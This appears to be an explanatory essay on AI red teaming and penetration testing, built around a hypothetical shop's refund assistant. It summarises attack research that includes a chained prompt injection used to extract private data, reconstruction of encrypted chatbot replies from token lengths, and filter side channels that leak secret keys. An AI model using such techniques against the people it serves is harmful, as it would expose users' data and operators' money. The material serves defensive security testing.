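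The shop's review might take an afternoon. The testers explain when they telephoned and what they said, and the support worker explains why the request seemed ordinary. The blue team finds the Friday alert in its log, so the detection software worked and the weekend rota was the problem. The testers and the blue team could then repeat the ten refunds over two weeks to see whether the alert still appears.

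This conversation works better if nobody is being judged. The ECB stresses that a TIBER-EU test has no pass or fail. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* cites an older warning that people who treat red teaming as an audit may share less about their weaknesses. If the owner fires the support worker who changed the address, the next person who makes a similar mistake will probably keep quiet about it.

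Banks must also write a remediation plan that gives the root cause of each shortcoming, the proposed repair, who is responsible for it and the risk of not making it. At the shop, the root cause is the support desk's lack of a reliable way to check who is calling, not the worker's mistake. Retraining that worker would leave the same route open through all the others.

A full test can take about a year. The bank has up to six months after the authority's notice to define the scope, followed by four weeks of threat intelligence, at least 12 weeks for the attack and up to ten weeks for the review. In that time the bank's systems will change, and an AI company may replace its model more than once. The ECB's normal interval of three years between tests therefore looks long for an AI deployment, although the shop could repeat the telephone call or the planted review much more often than the whole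 exercise.

### Microsoft's red team

Microsoft has had an AI red team since 2018. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) reports that by October 2024 the team had carried out over 80 operations covering more than 100 such products. The paper describes each operation by the system, the actor, the attacker's techniques, the weakness that let the attack work, and the impact. The table applies this scheme to one of the paper's examples, an assistant that summarises a user's e-mails, and to the attack on the shop.

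| Part of the scheme | Microsoft's e-mail assistant | The shop |
|---|---|---|
| System: the model or application under test | An assistant that summarises e-mails | The support assistant, its tools and the support desk |
| Actor: the person the testers imitate | A scammer | A fraudster who has bought from the shop before |
| Tactics, techniques and procedures: the stages of the attack, the methods, and the steps to repeat it | An e-mail with hidden instructions to show a malicious link | A telephone call, a new card on the account and ten complaints |
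| Weakness: what makes the attack possible | The model can't reliably tell the user's data from instructions | The support desk doesn't check callers, and nobody reads alerts at the weekend |
| Impact: the resulting harm | The user clicks the link and loses data or installs malware | The shop loses $500 |

Where possible, the team labels its tactics and techniques with entries from two public catalogues, MITRE ATT&CK for attacks on computer systems in general and MITRE ATLAS for attacks on AI. This makes operations easier to compare.

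Impact comes last in the scheme, but Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend starting from it and working backwards to the ways an attacker could cause it. The same model can do far more harm when summarising patients' records than when helping someone write stories. A red team that starts with a favourite jailbreak may produce an impressive transcript without finding any important harm.

In one operation, testers combined weaknesses to extract private user data. They first used prompt injections in languages that are rare in training data to learn the names of the product's internal functions. They then planted instructions in material that the model would read, which led it to write a script that called those functions and extracted the data when it ran. A test that stopped at the function names might have rated the finding as minor, because the names alone are of little use to an attacker.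 The testers wrote the injections by hand. In Bullwinkel and colleagues' experience, such simple methods often work at least as well as attacks that use the model's internal workings to compute how to alter an input, and real attackers are more likely to use the simple methods.

Microsoft's team also uses its own open-source program, PyRIT, to generate, send and score attacks automatically. People still decide which risks matter and design attacks on whole systems. CSET's *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* likewise warns that users of an automation framework must still work out for themselves what kind of failure to look for.

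Some of these 80 operations tested only a model, so they weren't end-to-end red teaming as defined above. The team also imitates ordinary users who run into a failure by accident, and in one case it tested an image generator for gender bias by asking for pictures of secretaries and bosses. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe five cases in detail. One concerns a conventional software flaw in a video-processing service. They don't report whether defenders noticed the testers in any of the five. The paper is good evidence that attacks on whole AI systems find things that attacks on models miss, but it contains little about detection and response, which count as half of the exercise in the bank tests.

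### Other meanings of "AI red teaming"

Official definitions don't settle what "AI red teaming" means. The 2023 US executive order defined it as a structured search for flaws, often carried out in a controlled setting and with the developers' help. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* quotes this definition and calls it strikingly vague. The definition doesn't require a particular attacker or goal, and the cooperative testing it describes is nearly the opposite of a secret attack on a live bank. Resilient Cyber's *Implementing GenAI Red Teaming* summarises a broader definition from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance. OWASP's definition covers models, the systems that deploy them and the interactions between the two.

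Practitioners also disagree about what red teaming means. In interviews for *Organization Matters* (2025), people at firms that test other companies' AI systems described it as simulating an adversary to find technical risks. Several other participants emphasised finding harmful content before the public does. One described a four-person team whose members each monitored a different set of keywords, which is very different from what a bank's red team does.

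The most familiar meaning of red teaming is probably probing a model for harmful output. A good argument for it is that a chatbot can hurt people without anyone breaking into a system. Members of Microsoft's team posed as users who were grieving or thinking of self-harm and held long conversations with a chatbot, which a team trying to steal data would have had no reason to do. Probing can also reveal harms nobody has thought of yet, whereas a benchmark measures those its makers already know about. Schwartz and colleagues add that members of the public can extend the range of risks that experts test, and that some failures appear only after several exchanges.

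Testing a model with prompts is worth doing, but it is a poor substitute for simulating an attack. CSET's *What Does AI Red-Teaming Actually Mean* reports that some experts consider prompting a model closer to stress testing, in which engineers push software to its limits, than to red teaming in computer security. It also points out that a definition based on prompts excludes AI systems that don't take written instructions.

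Sinha and colleagues argue that AI red teaming should be a specialism within cyber red teaming, which has already adapted to the internet, cloud computing and connected household devices. Attackers take the easiest way in, so a team that tests only the model or only the ordinary software isn't imitating a real attacker. Cyber red teams also have shared methods for planning, rules of engagement and reporting, and extending these to AI should be less work than inventing new ones.

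The review of AI and cyber papers behind this argument partly supports it. The AI papers left out planning, scanning, vulnerability analysis and the exploitation of ordinary software. The cyber papers covered more of the stages, but none reported exploiting an AI component. This split may come partly from how the papers were sorted, because a reviewer would probably file a paper about attacking a model under AI. Academic authors who test a single model also have no owner to plan with and no network to scan. The missing stages are still a problem if companies use these papers as a guide to testing their products.

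Microsoft's chained operation required someone who knew that rare languages can get past a model's training and someone who knew what to do with the names of internal functions. Neither AI specialists nor security specialists could have carried it out by following only their own field's literature. Sinha and colleagues want cyber teams to recruit AI specialists and AI teams to recruit security specialists, and the shop should look for both when it hires testers.

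Majumdar and colleagues see red teaming as a **critical-thinking exercise**. They argue that red teaming in either of the previous two senses starts too late, because it tests something people have already built. They want red teams to question a project's assumptions at seven stages: inception, design, data, development, deployment, maintenance and retirement. The team would include lawyers, managers and subject specialists as well as engineers, and would ask what people did, or failed to do, that could make the system fail in the real world. Historical precedents support their view. The US Army set up a school at Fort Leavenworth to teach officers to challenge the assumptions behind their plans, and after the Yom Kippur War of 1973, Israeli intelligence created a unit to argue against prevailing opinion.

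At the shop, such a team might have asked whether the assistant needed the power to issue refunds. If the owner had let it only draft refunds for a person to approve, the fraudster would have had to fool someone ten times. Asking that question takes less effort than any attack on the finished system. But a meeting can't show whether someone will read an alert on Friday night, and a red team that examines everything from the business plan to the retirement of the system is hard to distinguish from good management. Majumdar and colleagues also complain that red teams treat their work as a hunt for clever "gotcha" flags. That criticism applies less to the bank tests, where the flags represent functions that the bank has decided it can't afford to lose.

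Sinha and colleagues also describe the opposing view, that AI differs so much from other software that it needs its own red teams, vulnerability reporting centres and bug bounties (rewards for outsiders who report flaws). On this view, applying the practices of computer security to AI would impose the wrong structure on a field that is still changing quickly.

Bullwinkel and colleagues observe that a conventional vulnerability is usually reproducible, explainable and easy to grade. When a prompt produces a harmful answer, testers may not know how often it would do so, why it worked or whether everyone would call the answer harmful. Giving the owner a few months to repair a flaw before publication also doesn't suit weaknesses in models, because they are so hard to repair. Reading a model's worst output can distress testers, which is rarely a risk in network scanning.

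Sinha and colleagues reply that even if the systems differ in kind, attackers don't sort their opportunities into AI problems and software problems. They add that security engineers already work with flaws they can't repair. Spectre, a class of weaknesses in modern processors, has no general fix, and neither does the insecure protocol that directs traffic across the internet. In both cases, engineers block particular attacks and add other layers of defence. The argument is convincing for attacks on deployments like the shop's, where the injected review and the telephone call were part of the same fraud, but less so for harms without an attacker, such as bad advice to a grieving user, where a separate team with different expertise makes sense.

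Someone who buys "AI red teaming" could get red teaming, a penetration test, a security audit or adversarial testing. The buyer can find out which by asking whom the testers will imitate, what they will try to achieve, whether they may attack parts of the system other than the model, and whether the defenders will know about the test.

### The charge of security theatre

In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), Feffer, Sinha and colleagues wrote that presenting red teaming as a cure for every risk of AI comes close to security theatre, a measure that makes people feel safer without making them much safer. They had examined a large number of research papers and six red-teaming exercises, including tests of OpenAI's GPT-4, two versions of Anthropic's Claude and the public event at DEF CON.

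The exercises had little in common. Some had a definite subject, such as risks to national security, but more had a broad aim, such as finding "harmful" behaviour. Even with a broad aim, some testers with limited time kept returning to the same kind of harm because it was easy to produce, so risks that take longer to explore could go entirely untested. Only half of the exercises led to published examples of specific failures, and there was no standard for what a report should contain. Outsiders could therefore conclude very little from a company's statement that it had "red-teamed" its model.

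Feffer and colleagues object to using the term "red teaming", which public definitions leave vague, to quiet regulators' concerns. This criticism is narrower than their paper's title, which asks whether red teaming is a "silver bullet or security theater". They accept that companies may do effective work in private, and think the term can still be useful as a label for many kinds of testing. The exercises they studied involved models that are now several generations old.

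Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge the suspicion that red teaming is theatre and answer it with their own experience. The chained operation extracted private data, and the video-processing team replaced a vulnerable component after the red team found it. These cases show that red teaming can work, but not how often it does. Microsoft chose which cases to publish, and the paper gives the number of operations and products, but not the number of vulnerabilities the team found or the share that were fixed.

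Another reply is to define the practice more precisely, as several of the critics have tried to do. Feffer and colleagues drew up questions for organisers to answer before, during and after an exercise, such as which version of the model the testers will examine, whether the testers' resources resemble a real attacker's and who is responsible for repairs. A company that published its answers would find it harder to present a few hours of prompting as a simulated attack. Three of the five researchers, including Sinha, later helped to write the paper arguing that AI red teaming should be treated as a branch of cyber red teaming. Under the duties it lists, the system's owner defines the scope, gives the testers legal protection and allows them to publish after a delay, while the testers follow the rules and report what they find.

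Reporting a vulnerability to one company may not be enough when others sell similar models. Sinha and colleagues describe how researchers told OpenAI about a method of extracting training data. OpenAI fixed the problem, but Google later released models with the same vulnerability. Better coordination between the companies might have prevented this.

The bank tests go further. The authority must approve the scope, the threat-intelligence report and the attack plan, and it follows the test throughout. An outside red team must have a manager with at least five years' experience and at least two other testers with two years each. Banks that use their own staff as testers must bring in outside testers for every third test. These rules don't guarantee that a bank is secure, but they make it much harder for a bank to pass off a superficial test as a good one.

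No authority oversees the shop, so it would have to enforce any follow-up itself. Majumdar and colleagues warn that red teaming becomes just for show unless somebody tracks the findings, fixes the problems and checks that the fixes work without causing new ones. The shop's owner could start by having someone call the support desk again in three months with a different story.

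## Why tests of the parts do not settle the security of the whole

A shop can test its AI assistant's model, filters and refund tool, get a good and accurate score for each, and still lose money to a fraudster within a week. This can happen because the fraudster chooses which parts to attack, most attacks pass through several parts, and each part's failure rate depends on what the others send it. An assistant with a given set of component scores could therefore be very safe or very unsafe.

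### Attackers take the easiest route

Research on attacking machine-learning models often assumes an attacker who computes gradients, which show how small changes to an input would alter the model's output. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) searched the AI Incident Database, a public record of AI failures, and found no evidence of a real incident in which an attacker did this.

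Apruzzese and colleagues also obtained data from a security company whose detector uses deep learning to recognise phishing pages, which imitate a bank or a shop to steal passwords. In July 2022 alone, the detector could not confidently classify about 9,000 pages, and human experts had to check them. Most were unlike anything in the training data. They examined 100 evasive pages and found tricks known for decades. Bullwinkel and colleagues, who cite the study in support of their own experience, mention cropping, masking and stretching a company's logo, none of which requires any knowledge of the model.

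The paper's title claims more than this evidence shows. The sample came from pages that the detector classified with low confidence, so it would have missed any page that the detector confidently got wrong. On whether real attackers compute gradients, the researchers write, "We cannot prove it (yet)". *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), which deals with software that detects network intrusions, repeats that there is no concrete evidence of such an attack. It explains that outsiders usually can't see the deployed model's gradients and that these detectors don't accept queries from strangers. Attackers may also have changed their methods since 2022, because an elaborate attack becomes easy once somebody automates it.

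The argument about components needs only the weaker claim that attackers compare how much time and money different attacks take, and the number of attempts is a poor measure of that. In a 2021 contest, teams tried to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible. The winners needed 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-place team needed 608 and submitted first. Apruzzese and colleagues also found 88 papers on attacking machine learning among 1,549 from leading security conferences. Only three gave a cost in money, and none counted people's time. A shop that knows its model resists 98% of malicious e-mails still doesn't know whether a fraudster would find it easier to phone the support desk.

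### Routes cross several parts

The red team got its $500 through the support desk, so the model's resistance to prompt injection made no difference. An attack that defeats one part may also fail at the next, as the planted review did at the refund tool. Apruzzese and colleagues describe Facebook's spam detection as a series of layers, each mixing machine learning with other methods. A spammer has to get past all of them and doesn't get an immediate verdict, so it is hard to learn from each failure. With phishing, the last obstacle is the person looking at the page. In *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?* (2023), Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues showed people pages that had evaded a real detector. Some fooled most participants, but others were easy to recognise as phishing. Both kinds would count as failures in a test of the detector, although only the first is likely to capture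 many passwords.

### Surroundings change a part's failure rate

The early layers of Facebook's system block spammers' bulk attacks, so few events reach the bottom layer, where deep learning is most useful. Facebook would learn little from testing that layer on ordinary spam, because it mainly handles what the earlier ones miss. Similarly, if the shop's input filter removes the crude e-mails, the model receives fewer but more skilful ones, and may follow the instructions in a larger share of them than it did when testers sent it everything.

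A new kind of input can also change the rate. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested a model that accepts both text and pictures. It usually refused to help with illegal activities when they asked in text, but often complied when they wrote the instructions on an image. If the shop let customers attach photographs of their cracked kettles, its earlier e-mail test would still be correct for text, but the shop could learn almost nothing from it about the photographs.

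Bullwinkel and colleagues conclude that applications built on the same model may be vulnerable to very different attacks. Testers who attack only the model may therefore find problems that no user of the product could cause.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A fraudster e-mails the shop to get a forbidden refund. The e-mail has a probability of 0.5 of getting past the input filter. If it does, the model obeys it with probability 0.02 and requests the refund. An output filter then checks the request and misses it with probability 0.3. If the filter's chance of a miss doesn't depend on which e-mail swayed the model, then

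chance of success per attempt = 0.5 × 0.02 × 0.3 = 0.003

Even if each attempt has only a 0.3% chance of success, the chance of at least one success over 500 independent attempts is 1 − (1 − 0.003)^500, or about 78%.

The testers obtained the 0.3 figure by giving the output filter forbidden requests they had written themselves. In the working assistant, the filter receives only requests that the model has agreed to make. An e-mail plausible enough to sway the model, such as a detailed and polite complaint, may also produce a request that looks like an ordinary refund. Failures that tend to occur together like this are called correlated failures. If the filter misses 80% of the requests that the model actually makes, the chance of a successful attack rises to 0.8% per attempt and about 98% over 500 attempts.

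The relationship could also help the shop. Perhaps the model obeys only bizarre e-mails, and the requests it then makes are so odd that the filter misses just 5% of them. The table compares the three cases.

| Share of the model's forbidden requests that the filter misses | Success per attempt | At least one success in 500 attempts | At least one success in 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.05% | 22% | 1% |
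| 30% | 0.3% | 78% | 6% |
| 80% | 0.8% | 98% | 15% |

The separate tests would give 0.5 for the input filter, 0.02 for the model and 0.3 for the output filter in every row, so the shop can't use them to work out which row applies to it.

The last column shows the chance of a successful fraud if the blue team notices the fraudster and cuts him off after 20 attempts. In the middle row, it falls from 78% to 6%. To achieve the same result over 500 attempts by improving only the model, the shop would have to reduce the share of e-mails it obeys from 2% to 0.08%, a 25-fold improvement. No test of the model or the filters measures how quickly the staff react.

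If the shop also has an administrator's account whose password is the shop's name, an intruder who guesses it can log in and issue refunds without e-mailing the assistant. The figures in the table would still be correct for the e-mail route, but they would not measure the shop's overall risk.

### Reading encrypted replies by their length

In the worked example, the filters and the model sometimes fail, but a deployment can also leak information when every part works properly. Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues (2024) found in *What Was Your Prompt?* that someone watching encrypted traffic could often work out what a chatbot was telling its user.

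A language model produces its reply in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Many chatbots send each token as soon as the model produces it, so the user doesn't have to wait for the whole reply. Encryption hides a message's content but largely preserves its length. Some services sent the entire reply so far in each message, so an eavesdropper could subtract the size of one message from the size of the next to get the length of the newest token. For the sentence "I need more details about your rash.", the token lengths are 1, 5, 5, 8, 6, 5, 5 and 1, counting the space before each word.

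Many sentences fit the same list of lengths. Weiss and colleagues therefore trained one language model to turn the lengths into the opening of a reply, and another to reconstruct each later segment using the previous guess. They trained the models on a public collection of GPT-4's replies, so the models learned phrases GPT-4 often uses. In a test on 10,000 replies, the attack recovered the topic of 54.5% of the openings and reconstructed 28.9% almost word for word. It recovered the topic of about 38% of whole replies. When the researchers trained a model on general web text instead, its success rate on openings was only 5%, so the leak through the network was serious largely because the chatbot's style was predictable.

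The definition of success was generous. A program scored how similar each guess was to the original, and the researchers chose the threshold by judgement. In one case, the original sentence was about foods that help mental focus, and a guess about foods that help with weight loss still counted. But the attack also worked on real traffic from OpenAI and Microsoft services, where its success rate on openings ranged from about 18% to 53%.

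An adversarial test of the model would miss this leak because the text of the reply is acceptable, and a test of the encryption would miss it because the encryption isn't broken. The leak depends on how the shop uses the model. If the shop's software waits for the complete reply and then e-mails it to the customer, there is no stream of tokens to measure. If the shop adds a live chat window that shows each word as it arrives, an eavesdropper on a café's Wi-Fi might learn what a customer is discussing, even though the model and the encryption haven't changed.

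Services can add random padding to each message, send tokens in groups or wait until the reply is complete. Padding uses more bandwidth, and the other two make the chatbot feel slower. Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, adopted padding after Weiss and colleagues published their work, but this didn't end the problem. In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) used the sizes and timing of encrypted messages to detect whether a user had asked about a chosen topic, in their case the legality of money laundering. For 17 of the 28 models they tested, they projected that an eavesdropper could find a fifth of the conversations about money laundering without a false alarm, even if these made up only one in 10,000 conversations. They caution that this projection extrapolates from a smaller and tidier test.

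OpenAI and Microsoft added padding after McDonald and Bar Or reported the attack. In a test on one Microsoft service, padding reduced the attack's score from 97.5% to 92.9%, where 100% means perfect detection. McDonald and Bar Or think the remaining leak is probably not a practical risk with current techniques, though better techniques could make it one. They call the leak an "emergent vulnerability" because it comes from the combination of widely used practices, not from a mistake in any one system.

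### Safeguards that leak private data

A part that improves security or privacy when tested alone can make the whole system less secure or private. *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems* (Debenedetti, Severi and colleagues, 2023) gives several examples. A side channel is an indirect source of information, such as the length of an encrypted message or the fact that a filter has blocked something.

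Some services filter a language model's output to stop it from repeating its training data word for word. If the filter is perfect, any text that gets through can't have been in the training data. An attacker can test whether a particular string was in the data by repeating it many times in a prompt, which makes almost any capable model continue the pattern. If the model doesn't complete the string, the filter has probably blocked it, so the string was probably in the data.

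Debenedetti and colleagues used this to recover secret keys one token at a time. They simulated the filter and added 1,000 private keys to its list of forbidden text. Their attack recovered about 90% of the keys, with roughly 340,000 queries for each. The keys were only in the filter, so the attack did not depend on the model having memorised them. Someone testing the model without the filter could have correctly concluded that it didn't know the keys.

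The experiment with the keys was artificial, but the researchers also tried the method on GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant with millions of users. They checked which versions of a public program Copilot's filter blocked, and inferred that GitHub had last collected training data in about October 2021. That date was harmless, but the result shows that the method can work on a real product whose details are secret.

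Even a mathematical proof about one part may not apply to the system. Differential privacy is a method of training that limits how much any one record can affect the result. In its usual form, it guarantees that

chance of a result with the record ≤ *e*^ε × chance of that result without it + δ

and the same must hold with the two chances exchanged. A smaller ε means stronger privacy, and δ is a tiny allowance, which Debenedetti and colleagues set at 0.00001. With ε = 1, the record can multiply the chance of a result by at most about 2.7, apart from that allowance.

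Developers often remove near-duplicates from the data before training, because models are more likely to memorise repeated items. The researchers imagined an attacker who wants to know whether a certain picture is in the data and can add pictures of their own. The attacker adds 256 pictures, each similar to the target but not to one another. If the target is present, the software treats the attacker's pictures as duplicates and deletes them; otherwise, they stay. The attacker can then test whether the model learned from them.

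One record now changes 256 training examples, but the guarantee covers a change of only one. When the training method guaranteed ε = 1, the true value for the whole system was at least 7.5, which raises the limit, e^ε, from 2.7 to about 1,800. For guaranteed values of 1.5 and 3, the true values were at least 17 and 22. The proof and the software were correct, but the proof applied to the deduplicated data rather than the data people had supplied.

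A shop that rents its model can't change how the AI company trained it, but it could create a similar leak itself. To stop fraudsters who use several accounts, it might install a filter that rejects any e-mail too similar to one from another customer. Someone could then send a guess at a neighbour's complaint and learn from the rejection that the neighbour had written it. Debenedetti and colleagues showed this kind of attack on an image filter that compares queries from all users. The attack identified earlier queries with no errors on 2,000 images.

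They don't recommend abandoning these safeguards. They think developers should still remove duplicates, because leaving them in would usually leak far more. But someone has to examine the safeguard together with the parts around it before claiming it improves the system.

### The case for testing parts

The main objection to this argument is that component tests are more practical. They are cheaper than attacks on a whole deployment, testers can repeat them whenever the AI company changes the model, and they are better at locating a fault. If the output filter misses 30% of forbidden requests, the shop knows what to repair, whereas a red team that fails to get any money may leave the owner unsure which part stopped it. Researchers have another reason to study models alone. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to find a complete system that outsiders may test, or to build a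 realistic copy, and they stress that findings about models are still significant.

The objection is right that component tests are useful. The shop needed them for the calculation above, and it would be foolish to spend months simulating an attack before checking whether the model obeys half the malicious e-mails it receives. But component tests, however inexpensive, don't show whether the whole system is secure.

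Testers can get some of the missing information fairly easily by testing the parts together. The shop could run 10,000 malicious e-mails through a copy of the assistant with both filters switched on and the payment system disconnected. It should expect about 30 successes if the filter on the model's requests misses 30% of them, and about 80 if it misses 80%. The test is automatic and repeatable, and it measures the correlation directly. However, it covers only the e-mail route and can't show whether the staff would have stopped the fraudster after 20 attempts.

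A component test can sometimes settle the security of one attack route. An attack that must defeat several parts can't succeed more often than it defeats the strongest of them. If every forbidden refund has to pass through the refund tool, and the tool reliably refuses to pay more than $50, then no e-mail can obtain a $200 refund in one payment, however the failures of the other parts are correlated. This limit is useful because the tool applies the same rule whatever text the model has received. A model is harder to rely on in this way because its failure rate changes with its input.

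### A weak model inside safe limits

Strict limits on a model's tools can make up for the model's weakness against malicious e-mails. For example, two shops might sell kettles for $50 and use a model to issue refunds. The first shop's model obeys every malicious e-mail, but its refund tool pays only the card that bought the kettle, never pays more than the price, and stops after ten refunds a day until a person approves more. The second shop's model obeys only one malicious e-mail in a thousand, but its tool will pay any amount to any card.

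The second shop would score far above the first in a test of the models. Yet the first can lose at most $500 a day through its assistant without a person's approval, and the money goes back to people who bought kettles. At the second, a fraudster who sends 500 e-mails has about a 39% chance of succeeding at least once, and one success could empty the shop's account. The first shop has the safer deployment if its owner mainly wants to avoid ruin.

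Sinha and colleagues recommend designs of this kind, which don't rely on the model being perfectly secure. The limits need testing too, because an intruder with the administrator's password could change the refund tool's settings and remove the first shop's limit of $500 a day.

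## Penetration testing of an AI deployment

The shop's owner can pay someone to try to get the administrator's password or lift the refund limit, and so learn whether an intruder could. *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (Scarfone, Souppaya and colleagues, 2008) describes a penetration test as a test in which assessors mimic real attacks to find ways around the security features of an application, system or network. Most testers look for combinations of weaknesses that give them more access than any single weakness would.

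NIST's catalogue *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* lists penetration testing as control CA-8. Each organisation decides how often to test and which systems or components to include. According to the catalogue, a test can show how well a system resists adversaries within set limits on time, resources and skills. A company that advertises a "passed" penetration test therefore tells customers little unless it also says who did the testing, what they tested and how long they spent.

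### From planning to report

Scarfone and colleagues divide a test into planning, discovery, attack and reporting. In planning, the owner and the testers agree on the scope and sign the rules of engagement. *Conducting Penetration Test Exercises* (2024), the US General Services Administration's guide for its own systems, makes the system's owner responsible for backing up the system and warning any company the test might affect. Connections to third parties stay out of scope until those parties agree, so the shop would need agreement from the AI company and the payment company to test its connections to them.

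During discovery, the testers first gather information, such as which machines the shop exposes to the internet and which programs they run. They then check those programs against databases of known vulnerabilities. Software does this quickly, but a person working by hand may notice a new or obscure flaw that it misses.

In the attack phase, the testers try to exploit what they have found. A successful attack often gives them a little more access or information, so they repeat the discovery phase from there. For example, a tester who gets into a support worker's account might find a settings page that customers can't see, and then try to change the refund limit on it. The rules can require testers to stop just before a step that would cause damage, so the tester might show that the page accepts a new limit and then restore the old one.

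Reporting runs alongside the other three phases. The testers keep logs, and at the end they describe each vulnerability, rate its risk and recommend a repair. At GSA, they report high-risk findings to the system's owner during the test. The owner agrees not to change the system until the test ends or the testers approve, so that the testers don't end up examining different versions of it. The testers may not delete logs to hide their activity or keep their access after the agreed dates. They check the repairs afterwards.

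### What the testers know beforehand

In a black-box test, the testers know nothing about how the system works inside. A real attacker may know more because, as GSA's guide points out, they may spend months or years learning about a target, whereas most tests last a few weeks. In a white-box test, the testers have everything, including the source code and administrators' accounts. GSA normally uses a gray-box test, in which the testers get a network diagram, the system's security plan, the results of earlier scans and one account for each role.

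In a gray-box test of the shop, the testers would get customer, support worker and administrator accounts. They should also get the system prompt and a list of the tools the assistant can call. They could probably work out much of this themselves, but the shop would be paying them to find information it already has. If the owner also wants to know what a stranger could do, the testers should try that first. Scarfone and colleagues recommend this order because testers who have seen the inside of a network can't approach it as outsiders again.

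### Scans, penetration tests and red teams

A vulnerability scanner is a program that checks systems for known weaknesses. Scarfone and colleagues note that scanners often raise false alarms and check only whether a vulnerability might exist. A penetration tester tries to exploit the vulnerability to confirm that it exists. Suppose a scanner reports that the shop's server uses an old program for opening photographs. If the tester shows that a customer can use the program to read the order database, the owner would repair it at once. If the tester shows that the shop never runs the faulty part of the program, the owner could leave the repair until the next routine update.

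Scanners also have trouble with faults in a system's own rules. If the refund tool will pay twice for the same kettle, no database of known vulnerabilities will list that fault, because only this shop has it. GSA has people look for such faults by hand.

Penetration testers try to cover everything within the scope, whereas a red team that imitates one attacker can ignore any flaw it doesn't need. NIST's catalogue treats a red-team exercise as an extension of penetration testing that also examines the organisation's ability to defend itself. The defenders usually know about a penetration test. At GSA, the owner configures the system to allow the testers' connection, so a successful attack doesn't prove that an outsider could have got past the network's defences.

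The boundary isn't strict. Scarfone and colleagues also describe covert penetration tests, which only senior managers know about. These give a better picture of everyday security, but they cost more, carry more risk and leave many vulnerabilities unidentified. Scarfone and colleagues say that penetration tests often include social engineering, which means tricking people into revealing information, but *Offensive Security for AI Systems* (Harguess and Ward, 2025) says that tests of AI systems often leave it out. The shop should therefore check whether its contract covers telephone calls to the support desk.

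### The support assistant as a target

The table shows what a test of the shop's assistant might cover. The last column gives a result the testers would have to demonstrate.

| Part in scope | What the testers try to do | Example of a finding |
|---|---|---|
| Login and sessions | Get in without a password, or stay in after logging out | A session still opens a customer's account the day after she logs out |
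| Separation between customers | Reach one customer's data from another's account | The assistant reads out a stranger's address |
| Interface to the model | Use the model without passing the shop's checks | A stranger sends the model unlimited requests at the shop's expense |
| Retrieval store | Read or change passages without permission | A customer's account can edit the help article on refunds |
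| Tool permissions | Get a tool to do something the shop forbids | The refund tool pays $200 to a new card |
| Serving software | Exploit an outdated or badly configured program | A photograph of a kettle runs the tester's program on the server |
| Outbound network access | Make the server contact addresses it has no need to reach | The server sends order records to the tester's computer |

Few of these findings depend on how the model behaves. Even when they test the tools, the testers don't have to get the model to do anything. Bullwinkel and colleagues argue that one must assume a language model given untrusted input will produce arbitrary output. So the testers can write the forbidden refund request themselves and send it straight to the refund tool. If the tool issues the refund, the shop has a vulnerability, however well the model behaved in earlier tests.

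The same reasoning applies to customers' data. Bullwinkel and colleagues add that a model may reveal any private information in its input. If the shop's software gives the model only the logged-in customer's orders, no prompt can extract another customer's orders from that input. If the software searches all customers' orders and relies on the system prompt to keep them secret, the testers should report a fault even if the model never leaks an address. Poor separation between people's records also contributed to the failure of McHire, a hiring chatbot that McDonald's uses.

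An organisation that runs its own model has more serving software to test. Harguess and Ward suggest looking for machine-learning libraries with known flaws, debugging pages that reveal the model's internal details, and management interfaces that don't require a login. An intruder might be able to replace the model through such an interface. They also describe testers who build a copy of a model from its answers, which they can do because nothing limits the number of requests. That attack would hurt the shop's AI company most, but the shop would still have to pay for the requests.

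Experts disagree about whether to attack the live system. GSA requires tests on the live system, or on a final version just before launch. Harguess and Ward say that testers of AI systems usually work on a copy to avoid corrupting the model or exposing users' data. Scarfone and colleagues recommend considering a copy with invented personal data when a test might expose real records, but warn that copies usually differ from the original in ways that can hide vulnerabilities. The shop could test refunds on a copy with the payment system disconnected, then check logins, permissions and network settings on the live system, where an overlooked difference from the copy is most likely to matter.

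### A video file that opened a way in

Microsoft's red team found a flaw in the serving software of an AI application that processes videos. The application used an outdated version of FFmpeg, a popular open-source program for converting audio and video. The testers scanned the services behind the application, prepared a malicious playlist file, uploaded it and checked the responses for details of internal resources.

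The outdated FFmpeg made the application vulnerable to server-side request forgery, in which an outsider gets a server to send network requests on their behalf. Because the server is inside the organisation's network, other machines there may accept its requests but reject an outsider's. According to Bullwinkel and colleagues, the flaw could have let an attacker reach internal resources and gain more privileges. They don't list any data that the testers obtained.

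The application's team updated FFmpeg, which removed the known flaw, and moved it into an isolated environment that couldn't reach the network's other resources. The isolation should limit the harm from any undiscovered flaws in FFmpeg.

Prompting the model would not have revealed this problem, because the model was not involved. A scanner might have detected the old version of FFmpeg, but the testers showed what an attacker could do with it. Microsoft counts the operation as red teaming, although a search for technical flaws in one application is closer to a penetration test.

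### A finding that works 3 times in 50

Testers who find a page that skips the login check can usually demonstrate the flaw again whenever the owner asks, but a prompt injection may work only some of the time. Suppose the shop's testers write an e-mail that makes the assistant request a refund to a new card, and it works in 3 of 50 tries. The finding is real, since the three requests are in the log. But if the success rate is 6%, a developer who sends the e-mail once has a 94% chance of seeing nothing wrong, and may dismiss the report as a mistake. The developer would need 49 tries to have a 95% chance of seeing it work at least once.

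With 3 successes in 50 independent tries, the measured success rate is 6%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.3% to 16.5%. A fraudster who sends the e-mail 20 times has a 71% chance of succeeding at least once if the true rate is 6%, but a 23% chance at the bottom of the interval and a 97% chance at the top. The testers should therefore report "3 of 50", because "6%" alone looks more precise than it is.

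The testers also have to rate the risk. GSA uses the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which considers properties such as how complex an attack is, what privileges it requires and how much it harms confidentiality, integrity and availability. None of these properties is the attack's success rate, so the testers need to report that separately. A low success rate shouldn't reduce the urgency much if a fraudster can retry freely. It should reduce the urgency more if every failed attempt alerts the staff, or if the shop blocks an account after two suspicious e-mails.

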